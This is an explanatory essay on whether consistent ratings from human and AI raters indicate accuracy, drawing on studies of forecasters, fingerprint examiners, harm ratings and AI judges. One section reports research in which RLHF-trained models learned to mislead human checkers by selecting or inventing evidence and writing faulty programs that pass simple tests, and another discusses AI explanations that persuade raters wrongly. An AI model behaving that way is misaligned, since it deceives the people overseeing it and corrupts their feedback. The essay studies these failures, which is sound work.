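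Some of the assumptions behind consistency tests let us rule out explanations of a rater's answers. If we assume that her preference doesn't change within ten minutes, two conflicting answers in that time show that she made at least one mistake. If we assume that she is right more often than not, we can rule out that she is always mistaken. But if she never contradicts herself, these assumptions still allow that she made no mistakes. Whether we conclude that she made any depends on what else we assume.

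### A consistent misreading of the question

A rater may also report a real preference accurately but answer the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Other raters may take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "practical". The first rater's answers can be very stable because she has a clear opinion about which responses are informative.

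Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of responses and always picks the more informative one, but it is the more helpful one, in the sense the developer intended, in only 70 pairs. Her test-retest disagreement is 0 and her verdicts contain no cycles, yet 30 of them are wrong about helpfulness. If the developer wanted her own view of which response is more informative, none of them is wrong. The error rate depends on what the developer wanted to know, and a vague instruction may be more to blame than the rater.

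If a rater consistently misreads the criterion, a developer might mistake her disagreements with other raters for a difference in values and train a model to suit her, when it would be better to rewrite the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion. They also suggest statistical methods that check whether a question works the same way for different groups. Those methods depend on differences between groups, so they would miss a misreading that everyone shared.

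Keeping only the most consistent raters would not solve this problem, and it can change the results. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, on a 0–100 scale. For 18.6% of requests, leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether the request was harmful.

Raters can be consistent and still be wrong. A person who considers nearly everything extremely harmful will give scores close to 100, with little room to vary, so she will seem consistent whether or not her standard is sensible. Someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. Measuring how often raters make consistent errors requires knowing the right answers.

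### When an explanation makes a rater more consistent

A rater's verdicts can still be wrong after she has learned more about the subject. Suppose she compares two answers to a medical question ten times, with other work in between, and chooses A six times and B four times. An AI assistant then argues that B is better. She compares them ten more times and chooses B every time.

If one answer is better by her own standards, and those standards stay the same, there are two possibilities:

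| What the explanation did | Better answer | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out a real flaw in A | B | 6 | 0 |
| Misled her about A | A | 4 | 10 |

Her verdicts are identical in both cases. Scores can also become more reliable but less valid. If an explanation raises her reliability from 0.36 to 0.81, the ceiling on her validity rises from 0.6 to 0.9. But if it also lowers the correlation between the stable part of her scores and the target from 0.9 to 0.5, her actual validity falls from 0.54 to 0.45.

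Asking her whether the explanation helped can't settle whether it did, because the explanation may have changed both her verdict and her standards for what counts as a good reason. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one view of what was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people's judgments of their own rationality depend partly on which arguments they happen to have heard.

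They also suggest defining manipulation as an AI system pushing a person into situations where her choices serve her own wishes badly. This definition captures the difference between insight and persuasion, but to apply it, we would already have to know what she wishes.

Researchers could at least test whether raters follow whichever explanation they receive, by writing an equally polished explanation for each answer and showing each rater one of them at random. Suppose 90% choose A after reading the explanation for A, but only 20% choose A after reading the explanation for B. Then at least 70% of raters would choose whichever answer the explanation favoured. As with order effects, the average error rate across the two conditions is at least half of that, or 35%, if raters' preferences are the same in both. This would hold even if every rater kept giving the same answer afterwards.

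The assumption of fixed preferences might be false here. One explanation might truthfully describe a rare side effect and the other a lower cost, and a rater might reasonably prefer a different answer after reading each. Showing her both would remove that difference, although the order in which she read them might still influence her.

Better evidence of insight has to come from outside her verdicts. If the explanation says that A recommends a dangerous dose, a pharmacist can check the dose. Researchers can also give the rater new answers, some with the same kind of flaw and some without, and see whether she can tell them apart without the assistant's help.

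## How consistency relates to accuracy where the answers are known

Some tasks have known correct answers, so researchers can check how often consistent judgments are right. They have done this with forecasters, fingerprint examiners and AI models.

### Superforecasters

A research agency of the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The top 2% were called superforecasters. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether they were also more coherent and consistent than less accurate forecasters and university students.

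In one of the coherence problems, one jar holds 10 chocolate-chip and 30 plain cookies, and a second holds 20 of each. Someone picks a jar at random and draws a plain cookie, so the probability that it came from the first jar is 60%. The share of people who got this right was 55% among superforecasters and 28% in each of the other groups. Superforecasters did better on all five problems of this kind, but those who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong.

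The researchers measured consistency by asking participants for the lowest and highest probabilities that a word such as "likely" could plausibly mean in a sentence about a future event. Superforecasters gave significantly narrower ranges in 15 of 20 comparisons with the other groups. However, the event in the sentence affected superforecasters' reading of the word as much as other people's.

A score that combined all the tests correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in another. This is some evidence that more accurate forecasters are also more coherent, but it is little evidence about test-retest disagreement, because the measures of consistency did not involve answering the same question twice. A person can also give a narrow range and be wrong. Superforecasters had scored higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests and had worked in teams, and either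 could have improved both their forecasts and their test results.

Earlier studies that Mellers and colleagues cite provide more direct evidence. Researchers combined many people's forecasts and gave more weight to people who had done well on coherence tests. In some cases, this made the combined forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average.

### Fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints twice

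Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know that they had seen the prints before. They could declare a match, exclude the finger as the source, or reach no conclusion. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, so they could see whether right and wrong decisions were equally likely to recur:

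| First decision | Was it right? | Same decision seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Yes | 236 of 265 (89%) |
| Match | No | 0 of 4 |
| Exclusion | Yes | 426 of 470 (91%) |
| Exclusion | No | 68 of 226 (30%) |

Four false matches are too few to show that such errors never recur. Even if half of such errors recurred, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of these four did.

The evidence on exclusions is much stronger. Examiners repeated right exclusions at three times the rate of wrong ones, so a repeated exclusion is more likely to be right than one that isn't repeated. Suppose an examiner makes 100 exclusions, 10 of which are wrong. At these rates she would repeat about 82 of the 90 right ones and three of the 10 wrong ones. Errors would make up less than 4% of the exclusions she repeated and about 45% of those she didn't.

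However, the errors were not independent. Examiners who had wrongly excluded a finger the first time did so the second time in 30% of cases, compared with 3% for those who had not. The simple formula for test-retest disagreement would therefore underestimate their error rate.

Some prints probably mislead many examiners. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would repeat a false exclusion 19% of the time, and so would catch about 81% of these errors. The first examiner catches about 70% by looking again. Difficulty ratings were a good guide to which decisions would change. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or moderately difficult, and 69% of those they had rated harder. But the ratings did not predict which false exclusions would recur.

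### Ranking experts without an answer key

An examiner who reached no conclusion on any pair would never contradict herself, but her work would be useless. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore argued that researchers should look for two qualities in an expert, giving different judgments to different cases and similar judgments to the same case. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides the first by the second:

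index = variation between different items / variation between repeated judgments of the same item

For example, suppose three raters each score three responses twice. The numerator is twice the variance of the three average scores, because each response has two scores, and the denominator is the average variance within each pair of scores.

| Rater | Response A (true quality 80) | Response B (50) | Response C (20) | Index |
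|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality, with some noise | 85, 75 | 45, 55 | 25, 15 | 36 |
| Gives everything about 50 | 51, 49 | 50, 52 | 49, 51 | 0.3 |
| Judges length, with little noise | 21, 19 | 51, 49 | 81, 79 | 900 |

The index correctly gives a low score to the rater who hardly distinguishes between the responses, even though the scores she gives barely change. But it gives by far the highest score to the rater who judges by length. In this example the longest response is the worst, so she has the ranking backwards.

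The index is more closely related to accuracy when people are clearly trying to respond to the right thing. Mellers and colleagues cite an experiment with 12 experienced golfers in which the index was calculated from how far each ball travelled, without using the position of the target. The golfers' ranking on the index still had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. A golfer can see the target and wants to reach it, so if she hits the ball different distances from different places, she is almost certainly responding to the target. It is much less clear what someone rating AI responses is responding to.

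Results for professional judgment have been less encouraging. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and flight experience was unrelated to it. Either the index missed a real difference in skill, or experience had not made the pilots better at this task. Researchers would need to know how risky the scenarios were to tell which explanation is right.

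### Wrong answers that people find persuasive

An assertive tone can mislead people who rate AI responses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make AI models write more assertively or more hesitantly. They asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They marked more factual errors in hesitant responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones.

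Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of a response's overall quality. Tone may not have caused the high ratings, since good responses may also sound more assertive. But tone can be a poor guide to what a model knows. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertively a model writes and an internal measure of its certainty.

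RLHF can make this problem worse, because it rewards a model for responses that people are likely to approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, people had ten minutes to check a program, and could run it and write their own tests.

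After the model was trained, people approved its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, it had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

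In that version of the question-answering task, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The researchers counted an unsure response as a rejection of the model's answer. If a rater's errors were independent, an error rate of 58.5% would make her change about 49% of her answers on a retest. Someone who inferred her error rate from those changes, assuming that she was right more often than not, would estimate it at 41.5%.

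No one saw the same question twice, so the experiment did not measure whether people would repeat their errors. They might well have, because a misleading argument would still be there on a second reading. The experiment used small models from 2023 and strict time limits, so its error rates may not apply to people who rate today's models under other conditions. It does show that raters can be wrong more often than right when a model has learned to persuade them.

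### Consistent errors in AI models

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many of an AI model's errors a consistency check would miss. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions with known answers, many of them from professional exams. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text. For each kind of variation, they scored from 0 to 1 how well the model's answers to the original and three variants agreed, and counted 0.8 or more as high consistency.

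| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 34% |
| All cases | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

An answer was therefore almost six times as likely to be wrong when consistency was low. But 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) were in the high-consistency group, because that group was nearly nine times as large.

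Keeping only the high-consistency answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a reduction of about a third. But it would also discard roughly two right answers for every wrong one, and leave in most of the wrong answers.

A stricter filter would remove few of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues required perfect consistency, wrong answers that passed made up 5.05% of all cases, compared with 5.24% at the usual threshold. They report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. The figures for the strict threshold imply a higher share, about 96%, but on either figure, most of these errors would go undetected however many times the question was repeated.

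Comparing the two models would not catch all of the errors either. If the models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 cases they shared. Both were wrong on 282, and on 159 of these both were consistently wrong. Some overlap is expected because some questions are hard for both models, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

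The share of errors that a consistency check would miss also depended on the questions. It was 48% for the first level of an exam for financial analysts and 83% for questions that required calculations from financial tables. An investigator therefore can't apply the share found in one task to another. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring it on a small sample with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field.

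One of the ten variations reversed the meaning of the question, so the right answer changed. A model that gives the same answer to a question and its opposite contradicts itself, but a measure based only on matching answers would count this as consistency. Checking whether the answer changes when the question is reversed could catch some of these errors.

The fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their false exclusions, which may suggest that people's errors are less stable than those of AI models. The comparison is loose, though, because the examiners could switch to "no conclusion", and did so for about half of their initial false exclusions. They also looked at the same prints seven months apart, while the models answered several versions of a question with no memory of the others.

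### Which kinds of consistency track accuracy

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, compared several kinds of consistency on the same task. Lin combined 11 AI models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and had each rate 189 interviews for depression. The interviewees' own answers to a standard questionnaire about eight symptoms served as the gold standard.

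Lin measured a rater's accuracy as the probability that it gave a higher score to a person who met the questionnaire's threshold for depression than to a person who did not. A rater that guessed would have an accuracy of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an accuracy of 1. Half of the raters had an accuracy above 0.75.

Most raters' scores for the eight symptoms agreed well with one another, but this agreement had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02 across all raters that scored the symptoms separately). A rater's agreement with itself across different wordings of the instructions correlated much more strongly with accuracy, at 0.71. So did agreement between repeated runs, at 0.76, which Lin calculated from the probabilities the models gave each answer instead of running them again. When Lin repeated the analysis with 86 new interviews, the correlation with accuracy was −0.06 for agreement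 among symptoms and 0.67 for agreement across wordings.

Lin suggests that a model may rate all eight symptoms from one general impression of a person. The ratings will then agree whether the impression is right or wrong. Agreement among symptoms was more informative within a single model, where it typically correlated with accuracy at about 0.5. This agreement may help identify a badly chosen format for one model, but it cannot be used to choose between models.

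Agreement across wordings and runs is informative partly because noise limits validity, but the most stable rater is not necessarily the best. Lin chose the version of each model that agreed most across wordings. In the new interviews, this version was more accurate than the model's typical version for 9 of the 11 models, but more accurate than a simple default, which used the questionnaire's own wording and answers given as digits, for only 5.

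Measures of agreement based on correlation also can't detect a rater that scores everyone too high. Typical versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well (0.81 and 0.80). Out of 100 people, however, the first would have flagged 24 as likely to be depressed and the second 80, while about 30 met the questionnaire's threshold.

The finance study adds some evidence that certain checks are more demanding than others. When the options were reordered, every consistent error was the same wrong answer on all variants, compared with 68.5% of consistent errors when the questions were paraphrased. Paraphrasing may therefore change some wrong answers that reordering does not. But only questions with options could be reordered, so the type of question could explain part of the difference.

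### Whether the same holds for people

Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no clinicians rated the interviews. The study therefore doesn't directly show how well each kind of consistency indicates accuracy in people, though there are reasons to expect some of the same pattern.

People also seem to let a general impression affect their judgment of separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response the model had written for a different request. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely to contain factual errors or contradict itself. Annotators still marked both faults more often. If a rater's scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness always agree, they may reflect one overall opinion, so it would be a mistake to count them as three independent confirmations.

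The fingerprint results suggest that repeated judgments are informative in people too. The long gap between the tests probably made this check more useful, because the examiners were unlikely to remember their first answers. The correlation of 0.76 between stability and accuracy in models may therefore be too high an estimate for people retested on the same day.

Researchers could compare kinds of consistency by giving people pairs of responses that differ in a checkable fact. Each person would judge some pairs twice, some in two wordings, and some on several related qualities. The researchers could then see which kind of consistency best predicted how many pairs each person got right. The result might not apply to questions of taste or harm, where people may go wrong for other reasons.

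### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Consistent raters are not always more accurate, so developers can't assume that dropping the others will improve their data. In PluriHarms, dropping the less consistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating across all raters.

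The limited room to vary near the top of the scale may explain this link. Suppose that three raters are equally noisy and their scores vary around their true opinions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The form does not allow scores above 100, so any higher score becomes 100. Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as inconsistent if they are at least 15 points apart. If each rater scored two equally harmful requests, the results would be:

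| Rater's true opinion | Average score | Chance that the two scores are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 48% |
| 80 | 79 | 45% |
| 95 | 91 | 30% |

The last rater looks much more consistent than the second and gives scores 12 points higher on average, close to the difference in PluriHarms. The ceiling could therefore produce this kind of link. But the first two raters look almost equally consistent, so the explanation works only if many scores are close to 100.

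Researchers could test the ceiling explanation in two ways. The bottom of the scale should have the same effect as the top, so raters who find almost nothing harmful should also look consistent. Researchers could also measure consistency using only requests with average scores near the middle of the scale. If the more consistent raters still gave higher harm ratings overall, the ceiling would not be the main reason for the link.

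The measure of inconsistency may also penalise raters for noticing real differences. A gap of 15 points counts as inconsistent for all seven pairs of similar requests, although the researchers themselves judged one request more harmful in four of them. In one of these four pairs, both requests are for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the more harmful version asks for abuse over several days with descriptions of the injuries. A rater who scored them 70 and 90 would count as inconsistent despite putting them in the right order, while a rater who gave both 100 would count as consistent. To the extent that the filter relied on such pairs, it would favour people who distinguish less between requests, which is the fault that the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is designed to avoid.

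Carelessness would produce the same link. If careful ratings average 85 and random ones average 50, a rater who answers at random 37% of the time will average 13 points less than a careful rater and contradict herself more. In that case, removing her would make the results more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness is the whole explanation, because inconsistencies also appeared among raters who had passed attention checks.

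A third possibility is that people who consider many requests harmful have firmer opinions on the subject. Removing inconsistent raters would then give more weight to one side of a real disagreement. All three explanations predict that the average harm rating will rise after the removal, so the rise cannot show which is correct.

The share of verdicts that reversed, 18.6%, also cannot show whether the filter improved accuracy, because it includes changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Some verdicts would change even if researchers removed raters at random. Suppose 12 of 20 raters call a request harmful. If ten randomly chosen raters leave, the majority of those who remain will take the opposite view about 9% of the time and will be tied another 24% of the time. Random removal would not usually shift the average by 13 points, though, so the filter probably did more than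 random removal would.

Developers could test a filter that removes inconsistent raters on requests whose effects experts can check, for example by determining whether a set of instructions would really disable a safety system. If the more consistent raters agreed more with the experts on those requests, developers would have some reason to trust the filter on similar ones. Showing that a reward model predicts the remaining raters better would not be enough, since more consistent raters are easier to predict even if they are wrong.
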